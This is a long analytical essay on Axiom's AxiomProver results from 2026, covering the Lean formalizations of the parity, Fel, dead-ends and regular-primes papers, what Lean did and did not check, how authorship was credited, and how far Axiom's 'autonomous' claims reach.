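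AxiomProver marked these two assumptions as unused by starting their names, `_hn` and `_hn1`, with underscores. Anyone applying the theorem in another Lean file would still have to show that n and n + 1 share no factor with k. But the same proof works without the two assumptions, and deleting them gives a slightly stronger theorem than people had asked for.

The Lean theorem covers slightly less than the conjecture, because Chen and Gendron allow n to be any integer, while `n : ℕ` excludes negative numbers. This gap is easy to close on paper. Adding k to n doesn't change which pairs count, and it adds 1 + 2 + … + m to both sums, so their difference stays the same. A negative n therefore gives the same equation as some positive n.

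Chen and colleagues also wrote a short program, examples.py, that checks the equation for small values of n. This can catch a mistake in the formula, but because the program is in Python, it can't show that the definitions in the Lean file match those in the paper.

### Reading the other formal statements

*Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* describes its Lean files but doesn't print the formal statement, so a reader has to open problem.lean to see it. The main question is whether that file defines Fel's measurements through the coefficients of the Hilbert numerator. If it does, Lean has certified a formula about a polynomial, and readers who care about syzygies also need the standard algebraic theorem that connects that polynomial to syzygies.

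The theorem on regular primes states that for each α there is a constant C such that, for all large X, the number of failing primes up to X is at most C × X/(log X)^(2α). A reader should check that the formal statement fixes C before X. If C could depend on X, anyone could make the bound true by choosing a huge C for each X, and Lean would accept the proof even though the theorem would be worthless.

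In the dead-ends file, the reader also has to check that AxiomProver's formula is an informative answer.

For this, a reader needs to understand only the theorem and the definitions it depends on, including any from Mathlib, not follow thousands of lines of proof. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can usually do this far faster than they could check a long proof.

### The steps outside Lean

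Each paper also relies on something that its Lean files don't cover.

| Paper | What Lean didn't check | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Two classical lemmas, the deduction of the parity, and the geometry | Published proofs of the lemmas, about a page of argument in the paper, and Chen and Gendron's earlier work |
| Fel | The connection between the Hilbert numerator and syzygies | Standard algebra and Fel's earlier papers |
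| Dead ends | Decimal values such as 1.3 dead ends per billion | The authors' calculations |
| Regular primes | The consequences for class groups, modular forms and related objects | Theorems by Herbrand, Ribet, Leopoldt and others, and the authors' deductions from them |

The gap matters most for the parity paper, because the unchecked steps belong to the proof of its main number-theoretic result. The appendix describes the equation in Lean as "equivalently, the number-theoretic content" of the conjecture. The case k = 9, n = 3 shows that this is an overstatement. There is only one pair to count, (4, 3), and the two sums are F₉(4) = 4 and F₉(3) = 3, so the equation holds. But ⌊10/4⌋ = 2, so the conjecture's rule would give an even number of pairs.

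At n = 3, the equation is true but the rule about parity fails. This isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, which excludes n = 3 because 3 and 9 share a factor. The rest of the proof must therefore use the condition on shared factors, and that part isn't in Lean. Later in the same appendix, Chen and colleagues say that they formalized the equation but not the reduction to it.

Axiom later took an approach between proving every cited theorem in Lean and leaving whole steps out. On its publications list, it describes several September 2026 results as verified in Lean "assuming existing literature". One of them, the HJO conjecture, depends on two stated results from the literature. With this approach, people can write a known theorem into the formal statement as an assumption. Lean then checks that the conclusion follows, and readers check that the assumption matches a proved result.

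The same method would have suited the parity paper. With the two classical lemmas as assumptions, Lean could have checked both the equation and the deduction of the parity, without anyone having to add the lemmas to Mathlib. Only the lemmas and the geometry would have remained outside the Lean check.

### Outsiders run the files

Members of the Lean forum began testing Axiom's files within days, in the thread Nguyễn had started. On 7 February, Adam Topaz downloaded a repository and looked at how much of Mathlib its proof needed. A proof that still compiles when a few specific modules replace `import Mathlib` doesn't depend on the rest of the library.

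Bryan Wang suggested a Lean command that finds a small set of imports, and Topaz posted a list of four. Michael Stoll guessed that two of them were unnecessary. Topaz confirmed this, then replaced the list with seven modules that were more basic, covering finite sums, remainders, intervals of whole numbers and routine algebra. One of them, `Zify`, provides a tool to turn statements about natural numbers into statements about integers, which fits the way the parity theorem handles subtraction.

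These were the parity files, which Topaz had mistaken for Fel's. The first link in the thread led to the parity paper. Topaz discovered the mistake about an hour and a half after his first message about the code.

The mix-up was harmless, but it shows that a file can pass the test without containing the intended theorem. The file compiled and its proof was correct, so nothing in Lean's output could have alerted him. He could notice the error only by comparing the theorem in the file with the one he thought he was testing.

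For the right files, Wang and Topaz identified the same four imported modules, including the one on Bernoulli numbers. Apart from factorials, these numbers are the coefficients of the series t/(eᵗ − 1), and the printed proof multiplies by that series to handle the δ term in Fel's formula. The import is therefore some evidence that the Lean proof and the printed one treat this term similarly.

The wal.sh parity files and the forum members' tests showed that people outside Axiom could run the proofs. The forum tests also gave a rough idea of what the proofs depend on. Nobody in the thread reported comparing Fel's formal statement with his paper line by line.

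The notes for the Fel and regular-primes files now list a newer version of Lean. Updating a proof often requires small edits, and the notes don't show whether anyone made any, so anyone who repeats the tests today may be using slightly different files. Such edits wouldn't change whether the proofs are correct, since Lean checks the current text, but they would matter for deciding who wrote each line, which Lean doesn't record.

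### Referees and journals

Referees usually judge whether a result is new, whether it is interesting enough for the journal, and whether the printed argument is convincing. They can therefore help with the questions Lean leaves open, but they can miss things.

*Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* is the clearest case of a February paper appearing in a journal. Ono's publication list places it in volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, dated 2026. In the preprint, the authors thank anonymous referees for "helpful corrections", but the sign error is still there in the first definition of the syzygy power sums. Authors and referees can evidently overlook an error in a definition, and Lean can't catch such an error if it gets into the formal statement.

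A journal also appears to have accepted the regular-primes paper. Axiom Math's post about it has a link labelled "Journal" beside the links to the preprint and the code, though the text doesn't name the journal.

The parity paper has had at least some review. Its July 2026 version thanks a referee for comments but doesn't mention a journal or an acceptance. Neither this paper nor the one on Fel's conjecture states whether the referees ran the Lean files or read the formal statements.

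In May 2026 Axiom told Axios that five leading journals had accepted papers based on its system's proofs, and that more were under review. Axios did not name the journals or the papers. Axiom had withheld the dead-ends paper, so at most three of the February papers can be among those accepted, and at least two of the acceptances must have been for other work.

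## Writing the papers and sharing the credit

All four papers include the same statement: after AxiomProver had generated a solution, the human authors wrote the text without using AI.

That statement is about the writing, and the authors don't say whether they used AI for related tasks, such as searching the literature or understanding difficult Lean code.

### From Lean code to a readable proof

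Chen and colleagues describe this work most fully in the regular-primes paper. The authors have to understand the Lean script, recover the ideas behind it, and build a narrative around those ideas that leaves out the routine details. This is harder than changing the proof's format, because a Lean proof often follows whichever route suits the library, even when another would explain more.

Much of what they leave out is bookkeeping. The theorem has a power of log p in a denominator. On paper, anyone can cancel such a factor without comment, but the usual rule for cancelling in Lean requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. Lean also treats a prime as a natural number and its square root as a real number, so the file has to convert the prime before both can appear in one formula. Where the printed proof has "for all sufficiently large X", a Lean proof has to combine several thresholds into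 one.

The authors could also change the mathematics. In one step of the printed proof, they use the prime number theorem to bound how many different primes can divide a number of a given size. AxiomProver didn't need that theorem, so this step probably came from the authors. Axiom's post for general readers lists the theorem among the system's tools, but its writer may have been describing the printed proof.

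Lean code can need rewriting too, because a proof that the kernel accepts may still be hard for other people to build on. Seewoo Lee (2026), a co-author of three of the papers, announced in *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization*, the slides for a seminar talk on 6 February, that the proof of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem would go into Mathlib. Lee also described AI-written code in another project there as "messy" and below Mathlib's standard until people refine it.

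### What people added

The parity paper includes some mathematics that people worked out from AxiomProver's idea. Chen and Gendron had a rule for the even-or-odd label of a k-differential on a sphere when k is odd. The rule uses only the prime factors of k that leave remainder 3 or 5 when divided by 8. For each marked point, one counts how many of these factors the half-order shares with k, including repeats. The point is included if this number is odd and the total for k is even, or the other way round. The label is even or odd according to how many points are included.

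In Remark 3, Chen and colleagues replace this with a shorter rule. Let d be the greatest common divisor of k and the half-order. The point counts if the Jacobi symbols (2/d) and (2/k) differ. For an odd number n, (2/n) is +1 if n leaves remainder 1 or 7 when divided by 8, and −1 if it leaves 3 or 5.

If k = 15 and a sphere has half-orders −3, −5 and −7, their greatest common divisors with 15 are 3, 5 and 1, which give the symbols −1, −1 and +1. The symbol for 15 is +1, so the first two points count and the label is even. The new rule is easier to use for large k because finding a greatest common divisor doesn't require factoring.

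AxiomProver received only the conjecture about pairs, without the geometry, so it had presumably never seen the rule that Remark 3 simplifies. It found the link to Jacobi symbols, and people then applied that link to the original geometric problem.

The additions to the other papers are mostly background, examples and consequences. *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* has a history section on other places where the T polynomials appear. One is the problem of counting the ways to pay an amount with given coins, which J. J. Sylvester studied in 1882. The authors say the proof doesn't use any of this.

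They also work through three sets of coins and provide a hand-written script for the calculations. The largest example has coins of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which can't make five amounts (1, 2, 3, 4 and 7). Its Hilbert numerator has fifteen terms, with exponents up to 35. Fel's formula gives K₀ = 5 + (28 − 1)/2 = 18.5, and calculating K₀ from the fifteen terms gives the same value. This lets readers check that they have understood the definitions, but it doesn't add to the proof.

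In the dead-ends paper, Chen and colleagues introduce the subject with a short walk from 5 to 51 to 519. They also list a square factor for each of the ten extensions of the eighteen-digit dead end, and an appendix shows how to reduce the 1,024 infinite products in the density formula to 22.

People also had to relate the theorem to earlier work, and in doing so they made the most serious mistake in the four papers. In their notice about Mirsky's 1947 result, the authors explain that they had relied for the status of the question on the 2024 paper by Miller and his co-authors, which doesn't cite Mirsky. Miller commented on an earlier version of the dead-ends paper, as did the economist and mathematician Scott Kominers.

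The regular-primes paper has the most material outside its Lean proof, since people derived all the consequences for class groups and related objects. They compare one of these, about p-adic L-functions, with the Riemann hypothesis, but explain that such a result is standard in the p-adic setting. They also state, without giving a proof, that a version of the theorem holds for a wider family, the generalized Bernoulli numbers. The Lean theorem doesn't cover that claim, so it has less support than anything else in the paper.

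### Pairing a paper with a formal proof

In May 2026, Ono told Axios that Axiom wanted to publish journal papers with readable proofs alongside Lean proofs from AxiomProver. He said that, to Axiom's knowledge, it was the first to bring this model into journals "in this explicit way". At the time, Axiom had eight papers on arXiv and six more in preparation.

The claim is narrower than it may sound, because people had already published both a conventional and a formal proof of a theorem, although they had produced the formal proof themselves. Lee's slides describe the case of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. A journal published the proof in 2005, although its referees were only 99% certain that it was correct. Hales and 22 other people completed a formal version in 2014, which also appeared in a journal.

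Writing a paper from an AI system's Lean proof also had a recent precedent. Lee cites a January 2026 preprint in which N. Sothanaphan wrote up Aristotle's Lean proof for one of Erdős's problems. ChatGPT had found the argument, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. Ono's claim could still be right about journals, since Sothanaphan's write-up was a preprint.

Lean checks the formal proof, and the printed proof may be a different one, so a paper can contain a mistake even when the formal proof is correct. For example, when the Fel paper explains why two definitions of the T polynomials agree, it multiplies by n! where it should divide. For a single coin worth 3, the coefficient of t² in e³ᵗ − 1 is 9/2, but the printed expression gives 18. This small error doesn't affect the theorem, because Lean checked a proof of it, but a reader who follows the printed explanation line by line will get stuck.

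Axiom continued this practice after February. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (March 2026) and *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (July 2026) both include nearly the same statement that people wrote the text without AI.

The order of work sometimes changed, though. For *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*, people gave AxiomProver a first draft that already contained proofs. Its authors also wrote the paper without AI, except for some interactions they describe in a separate section. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* has an appendix, added partly to clarify the division of labour. In it, the authors explain that people supplied the theorem statements and that nobody asked AxiomProver to choose the main theorems or organize the paper.

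### Author lists and labels

AxiomProver is not an author of any of the four February papers. The authors credit it in the abstracts and in the sections about the experiments.

The Fel, dead-ends and regular-primes papers each list 21 authors in alphabetical order, with symbols marking three roles. Five people are mathematical contributors: Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Seewoo Lee, Ono and Jujian Zhang. Sixteen are engineering contributors, including Lau and Zhang, who have both labels. The two principal investigators (a term that usually means the leaders of a research project) are Shubho Sengupta and Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, who signs as Letong Hong.

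The parity paper assigns credit differently. Its five authors, Dawei Chen, Evan Chen, Lau, Ono and Zhang, thank an 18-person engineering team by name, including Lau and Zhang themselves. The other engineers and the principal investigators built or led the same system as in the other experiments, but here they are thanked rather than listed as authors. The authors don't explain the difference. They may have followed the usual practice in pure mathematics, where people who build a tool don't normally get authorship for a theorem proved with it.

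The labels aren't job titles either. Axiom's document about the Putnam contest listed Ben Eltschig among its mathematicians and Hugh Leather among its leaders, but the February papers list both as engineering contributors.

Three of the engineering contributors, Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026), describe AXLE as a service that had handled millions of requests inside Axiom. The company used it in training its models, in the Putnam contest, and in its work on Fel's conjecture and "Partial Vandiver", which is apparently the regular-primes project. An engineer who worked on AXLE could therefore have contributed to every result without working on any particular theorem.

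The labels apply to a whole paper, so they don't identify who wrote the problem statements, who compared the formal statements with the intended ones, or who drafted the text. Lau could plausibly have done some of the checking, since he has both labels and later signed an appendix that explains how to verify AxiomProver's files. But no source confirms that he did so in February.

Lee's slides credit the regular-primes theorem differently, to "AxiomProver, Chen–Lau–L.–Ono–Zhang". This puts the system first and leaves out everyone who was only an engineering contributor or a principal investigator. Lee also names AI systems beside people for several results from other groups, so this seems to be a general convention for the talk.

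It remained hard to tell who did what in some of Axiom's later work. In its publication list, Axiom Math begins the entry for a result on the Collatz conjecture by crediting Lau with sharpening a recent theorem. It ends the entry by crediting AxiomProver with developing the refinement and formalizing the main result. The first sentence alone gives a different impression of who did the mathematics.

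### Ken Ono's part

Ono was new to the company when the papers appeared. He had announced in December 2025 that he was taking leave from the University of Virginia, according to Khanh Linh (2026) in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*. Hong, whose company he joined, was his former student.

He described the job in an April interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). He said he wasn't an engineer and couldn't write the code, but had been learning how the system worked. He spent much of his time thinking about how successful habits in mathematics might translate into code, and explaining to engineers how mathematicians work. He had written three internal papers for them in the previous week.

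This suggests that part of his contribution was to AxiomProver itself. But he was describing his work in April, and he didn't connect those internal papers to any of the February results.

In the same interview, Ono estimated that finding a solution takes 90% of a mathematician's mental effort, but that the solution may fill only a third of the paper, with the rest restating or framing what people already know. On that estimate, AxiomProver did the part that takes the most effort in the three experiments where it proved the whole theorem, and people still had most of the pages to write. Ono also expected AI to help him avoid missing references, which would have been useful for the dead-ends paper.

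Before he joined Axiom, he had also said that AI didn't know how to generate good questions and that mathematics would always need people who could. The remarks appear in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview from a May 2025 meeting. People chose every problem in the February experiments, which fits that view.

Ono has also been Axiom's main public voice on mathematics. He told Physics Today that he owns shares in the company and receives a salary similar to his former pay at Virginia. The magazine first reported that he had no equity, then corrected this after he clarified. His descriptions of his own work are still the best available, but his claims about Axiom's place in the field come from someone with a financial interest in the company.

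Ono's part is easiest to trace in the parity and Fel papers. Dawei Chen brought him the parity conjecture, and Ono had worked with Fel and Amdeberhan on the T polynomials. These connections explain how two of the problems could have reached Axiom, but they don't show whether Ono wrote either problem statement, checked AxiomProver's first argument for the parity conjecture, or drafted the papers.

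There is little evidence of Ono's role in the other two papers besides his label as a mathematical contributor. The regular-primes paper discusses modular forms and cites a book by Ono on the subject, so he may well have suggested some of the consequences in that area. But Lee has also worked with modular forms, as a maintainer of the sphere-packing project, so we can't tell from expertise alone who wrote those pages.

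## What Axiom meant by "autonomous"

Axiom described all four February results as autonomous or automatic, although people chose every problem and wrote every problem statement and paper. These terms applied only to the work between AxiomProver receiving its input files and returning its output. Axiom usually explained this in the detailed parts of its papers and posts, but often left it out of headings and abstracts.

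### The claims and their scope

The broadest phrase, "Zero human involvement", comes from Axiom Math's post of 5 February about Fel's conjecture. It introduces a paragraph about what happened "after kickoff", when nobody steered the system with hints, added helper lemmas or patched the Lean proof by hand. Without that context the phrase would be false, since people had picked the conjecture and written out the definitions. In the next paragraph, Axiom calls the post a case study of one workflow, "not a sweeping claim about automating research", and says the team was interested in getting a proof that others can check without relying on the system's own explanations.

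The abstracts of the Fel, dead-ends and regular-primes papers use the phrase "produced automatically". *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* and the dead-ends paper explain what "produced" means by listing the input files and the two Lean files that AxiomProver "autonomously provided" in return. In the regular-primes paper, Chen and colleagues write that the system proved the theorem from its statement alone and add, "No human assistance was provided."

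In May, Ono told Axios that "in some cases" the system had received an open research problem and autonomously produced a complete, verified proof over roughly 24 hours, nearly three times as long as its slowest solution in the Putnam contest. The article doesn't name the cases, so it's unclear whether they include any of the February results. It also gives no figures for cases in which the system took longer, needed help or failed.

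### Autonomy in a run and over a project

A run is autonomous if nobody gives the system hints, adds lemmas or repairs the proof during the run. A project would be autonomous if the system also found a worthwhile question, established that nobody had answered it, stated it in words, confirmed that the formal statement had the intended meaning, and explained the result to other mathematicians. Axiom didn't claim that any of the February results met this second standard, and none of them comes close to meeting it.

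Autonomy within a run is still a substantial claim, because one good hint can give away most of a proof. For example, telling AxiomProver to replace z with eᵗ in Fel's problem would have given it the main idea of the printed proof.

But the claim doesn't limit how much people can help beforehand. If they wrote a complete proof in the input file and the system translated it into Lean without further help, that run would also be autonomous. Judging how much the system contributed requires checking what the files contained.

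Axiom says the main runs for Fel's conjecture, dead ends and regular primes were all autonomous. The dead-ends run is the most impressive of these because people withheld the answer as well as the proof. For regular primes, Chen and colleagues say the main run had no hints, but they don't say the same of the extra experiment that produced the constant 10.

A project can include an autonomous run and still overlook earlier work, as happened with Mirsky's paper. A run that is autonomous in Axiom's sense, with no hints, could also involve remembering an answer. Language models learn from very large collections of text, which could have included Mirsky's formula or later work that uses it. Axiom hasn't described AxiomProver's training data, and the February papers don't mention whether the system could search the web during a run. AxiomProver wouldn't have needed Mirsky's paper, since the formula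 follows fairly directly from inclusion–exclusion, a standard method.

Readers also have to take Axiom's word that nobody intervened, though nothing suggests that anyone did. The company published the input and output files but no logs of what happened in between. A Lean proof looks the same whether or not a person repaired a lemma halfway through.

### The two phases of the parity work

The parity result is harder to classify because AxiomProver worked on it in two phases, and people did some of the work in between. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that the system ran "fully autonomously", but this describes only the Lean phase. They say that after receiving its two input files, the system produced problem.lean and solution.lean without feedback, hints or corrections.

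For the discovery phase, they gave the system only the conjecture, and they credit it with having "autonomously discovered" the key observation. This rules out help at the start but doesn't explicitly rule out help along the way, such as telling the system that one line of attack looked promising. They wrote the passage to be transparent, so they would probably have mentioned such exchanges, but only their description of the Lean phase explicitly rules them out.

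People then gave AxiomProver the equation to prove. AxiomProver had already found the reduction to those sums itself, so they weren't giving it a new idea. The equation would have been an enormous hint to a system starting from the conjecture, because finding it was the hard part.

They did supply judgement. In the other three experiments, Lean's kernel could check whether a proof worked, but in the discovery phase a person had to read the argument and decide. If AxiomProver had returned ten ideas and only one was good, the person who recognized it would have done part of the discovering, whereas if it returned a single correct argument, the person did roughly what a referee does. Chen and colleagues write that the system "returned" the reformulation and the reduction, which sounds like a single answer, but they don't say how many attempts came before it.

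Each phase may well have been autonomous, but the proof of the conjecture as a whole didn't come from one autonomous run, and people decided how to get from one phase to the next. Chen and colleagues' description of the workflow at the end of the appendix fits this better than "fully autonomously" does. In it, a mathematician poses a conjecture, and the AI helps to find known results, restate the problem and formally verify parts of the proof.

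### Runs, failures and costs

If a prover has a 5% chance of proving a theorem in one run, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs. Its developers could truthfully call the successful run autonomous. The proof would be just as correct as one found on the first run, and the system would still have found it, since picking out a file that Lean accepts takes no mathematical judgement. But anyone using the prover would need to know whether a proof is likely to take one run or 50.

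Repeated runs involve more human judgement when the system also writes the formal statement. A person might reject a run and start another because AxiomProver had misstated the problem or because its formula for dead ends was uninformative. That person would have helped to select the successful run without helping during it.

Developers can also change the system between runs. If AxiomProver had failed on Fel's conjecture, engineers could have studied the failure, improved its handling of power series and tried again. The final run would still meet Axiom's definition, even though people had used their knowledge of the problem to help. There is no evidence that this happened, but the February papers describe AxiomProver as under development and give a version number only for Lean, so readers can't tell whether the same version of the system produced all four results.

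The papers and the February post leave out most of what one would need to judge this:

- how many other problems Axiom tried, and how many of those attempts failed
- how many runs each success took
- how long the runs lasted and how much computing they used
- whether engineers changed the system between runs.

The regular-primes paper is a partial exception, because its authors mention other experiments on the same theorem, though not whether any of them failed.

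The lack of reported failures also makes it hard to assess Axiom Math's conclusion from the Fel experiment that the limiting factor is "rarely AI in the abstract" but rather the quality and breadth of the shared library. The team had picked a problem that suited Mathlib, and the system solved it. To show that the library is usually the obstacle, Axiom would also need to report how often the system fails when the library already has what the proof needs.

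Axiom had disclosed more about the Putnam contest two months earlier. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives the time and number of tokens for each of the twelve problems, for a total of about 45 hours and 105 million tokens.

Even these figures may not include all the time and tokens the system used. Problem B4 was one of the four that the system solved only after the competition, but its entry lists only 112 minutes and 249,000 tokens, the lowest token count of all. Axiom may have started that run late, or the system may have already failed on B4 and the entry covers only the successful run. The document doesn't include the number of attempts.

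The contest figures can't substitute for the missing February ones either. Putnam problems have short, self-contained statements, and their authors know a solution exists. The contest proofs were also written for an older version of Lean, 4.21.0, and AxiomProver may have changed since then.

### Six conjectures out of ten

Axiom came closer to publishing a success rate in May, in *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*. A partition is a way of writing a whole number as a sum, such as 4 = 2 + 1 + 1. Cristina Ballantine, George Beck, Brooke Feigon and Kathrin Maurischat had attached a polynomial to each partition, added up the reciprocals of these polynomials over all partitions of a number, and studied the resulting fractions. They posted ten conjectures about these fractions on 11 May. Axiom gave AxiomProver one task for each conjecture and reported the outcome in its paper, dated 19 May.

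AxiomProver proved six of the conjectures. Two of these were already known to be equivalent, so the six amount to five separate results.

It also found a counterexample to part of another conjecture. The proposers had conjectured that certain lists of coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each number inside the list is at least the product of its two neighbours. One of the lists is 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10, 4. The second 18 breaks the rule, because its square is 324 and the product of its neighbours is 18 × 20 = 360. The proposers told Axiom's mathematicians that they had meant to exclude this case and one other small one. The corrected conjecture is still open, as are the remaining three.

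This is better evidence about the system's abilities than four successes without a list of failures, because other people wrote the ten conjectures and Axiom reported the outcome of each. But Axiom chose which list to try. The conjectures were only eight days old, so few people had had time to work on them. The printed proofs also build partly on results from the proposers' paper.

The failures are also relevant to Axiom's claim about the library. The six proved conjectures are about common factors or the values of polynomials at particular numbers. The three on which the system made no reported progress are about whether a polynomial can be factored, or how its coefficients rise and fall. All three concern the same family of fractions as one of the proved conjectures, so a missing definition is unlikely to explain the failures. A proof might need tools that Mathlib lacks, but it's at least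 as likely that the system couldn't find the right idea.

If a prover succeeds on 60% of problems, it will solve four in a row about 13% of the time, and its developers will need to try six or seven problems on average to get four successes. Four published successes are therefore compatible with a fairly high failure rate. These figures don't estimate how many problems Axiom tried in February, since those problems were different and the team had picked them partly for feasibility.

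The May paper still omits the number of runs, the time, the computing cost, and how long the system worked on the unsolved conjectures before someone stopped it.

People also had to use some mathematical judgement. The printed version of the tenth conjecture is false if read literally. Axiom's mathematicians proved the version they believed the proposers had intended, but they don't say whether people or AxiomProver corrected the statement.

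### The wording of later papers

After February, Axiom began to define its terms. *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* and *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* use "autonomously" to mean that AxiomProver, after receiving the input files, generated both Lean files "without further mathematical intervention in the proof script". Both papers also say that their authors didn't write or repair the Lean proofs line by line. This definition covers autonomy within a run and does not rule out people restarting the system or changing its settings.

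Axiom applied the word to quite different tasks.

| Subject | What people gave AxiomProver | What Axiom says it did autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Prime values of Ramanujan's τ | A theorem, two lemmas, three earlier papers and two results to assume | Proved and formalized the theorem and lemmas |
| Chebyshev quotients | Three theorems, in two tasks | Produced and formalized the theorems |
| Partition polynomials | Ten conjectures, in ten tasks | Formalized and proved six of them |
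| Record compositions | Three theorems | Produced and verified the results |
| Collatz conjecture | A request to formalize and improve a recent theorem | Developed the improvement |

People gave AxiomProver the most help with *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes*. The theorem says that if the abc conjecture is true, the number of primes up to X that appear among the values of τ, ignoring signs, is at most a constant times X^(13/22). People supplied two lemmas. The first bounds that number by X^(13/22) plus two other counts, again up to a constant, and the second bounds those counts by roughly X^(4/9) and X^(1/5). Both exponents are smaller than 13/22, so the theorem follows in one line. The input files therefore contained an outline of the proof for AxiomProver to fill in, though the run could still be autonomous in Axiom's sense.

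The exponent 13/22 came out of a discussion between people. An earlier version of the paper had a weaker bound, X^(9/10) × log X. The authors improved it after the mathematician whose result they were using pointed out that they could replace an exponent of 9/10 with 1/2.

*Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* states in its appendix that its authors wrote the theorem statements and that AxiomProver was "not being asked to choose the main theorems". The abstract describes the theorems as "autonomously produced", which could give the impression that the system thought of them. The authors explain that there were two tasks because AxiomProver had finished the first theorem before they had settled on the other two. For the second task, they gave it an exact copy of its first Lean file. People also passed the system's own output back to it in the parity work, but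 here readers know what the input files for both tasks contained.

*Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* says that AxiomProver received no solution, so it had to find the proofs as well as write them in Lean. The paper answers an open question about whether a known way of counting certain arrangements of numbers can be refined to account for the order of some block lengths. For block lengths 1 and 2, there are 20 arrangements in that order and 10 in the reverse order. But the theorem that AxiomProver received already contained the general formula for these counts, and the paper doesn't explain who or what found it. In the dead-ends experiment, AxiomProver had to find the formula too.

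By the autumn, Axiom was using "autonomous" much less. Its publication list has nine entries from September and October 2026 that include descriptions, and only the one on the Collatz conjecture uses "autonomously". In seven of the others, Axiom credits AxiomProver only with formalizing or verifying the results.

The remaining entry is about a conjecture of Bachmann and van Ittersum that every polynomial in three variables satisfying two particular rules can be built from simpler ones that involve only two variables at a time. Axiom Math credits its mathematicians with the proof and describes the work as "weeks of human–AI collaboration", but it doesn't specify which ideas came from people and which from AI. A definition of "autonomous" based on one uninterrupted run would be of little use for work like this.

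AxiomProver had more freedom with the Collatz result than in the February experiments, where people fixed the question before each run. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, and AxiomProver was asked to formalize and improve his work. As far as the entry shows, people left it to the system to find an improvement. They still chose Mazur's theorem as the starting point, and the paper is Lau's.
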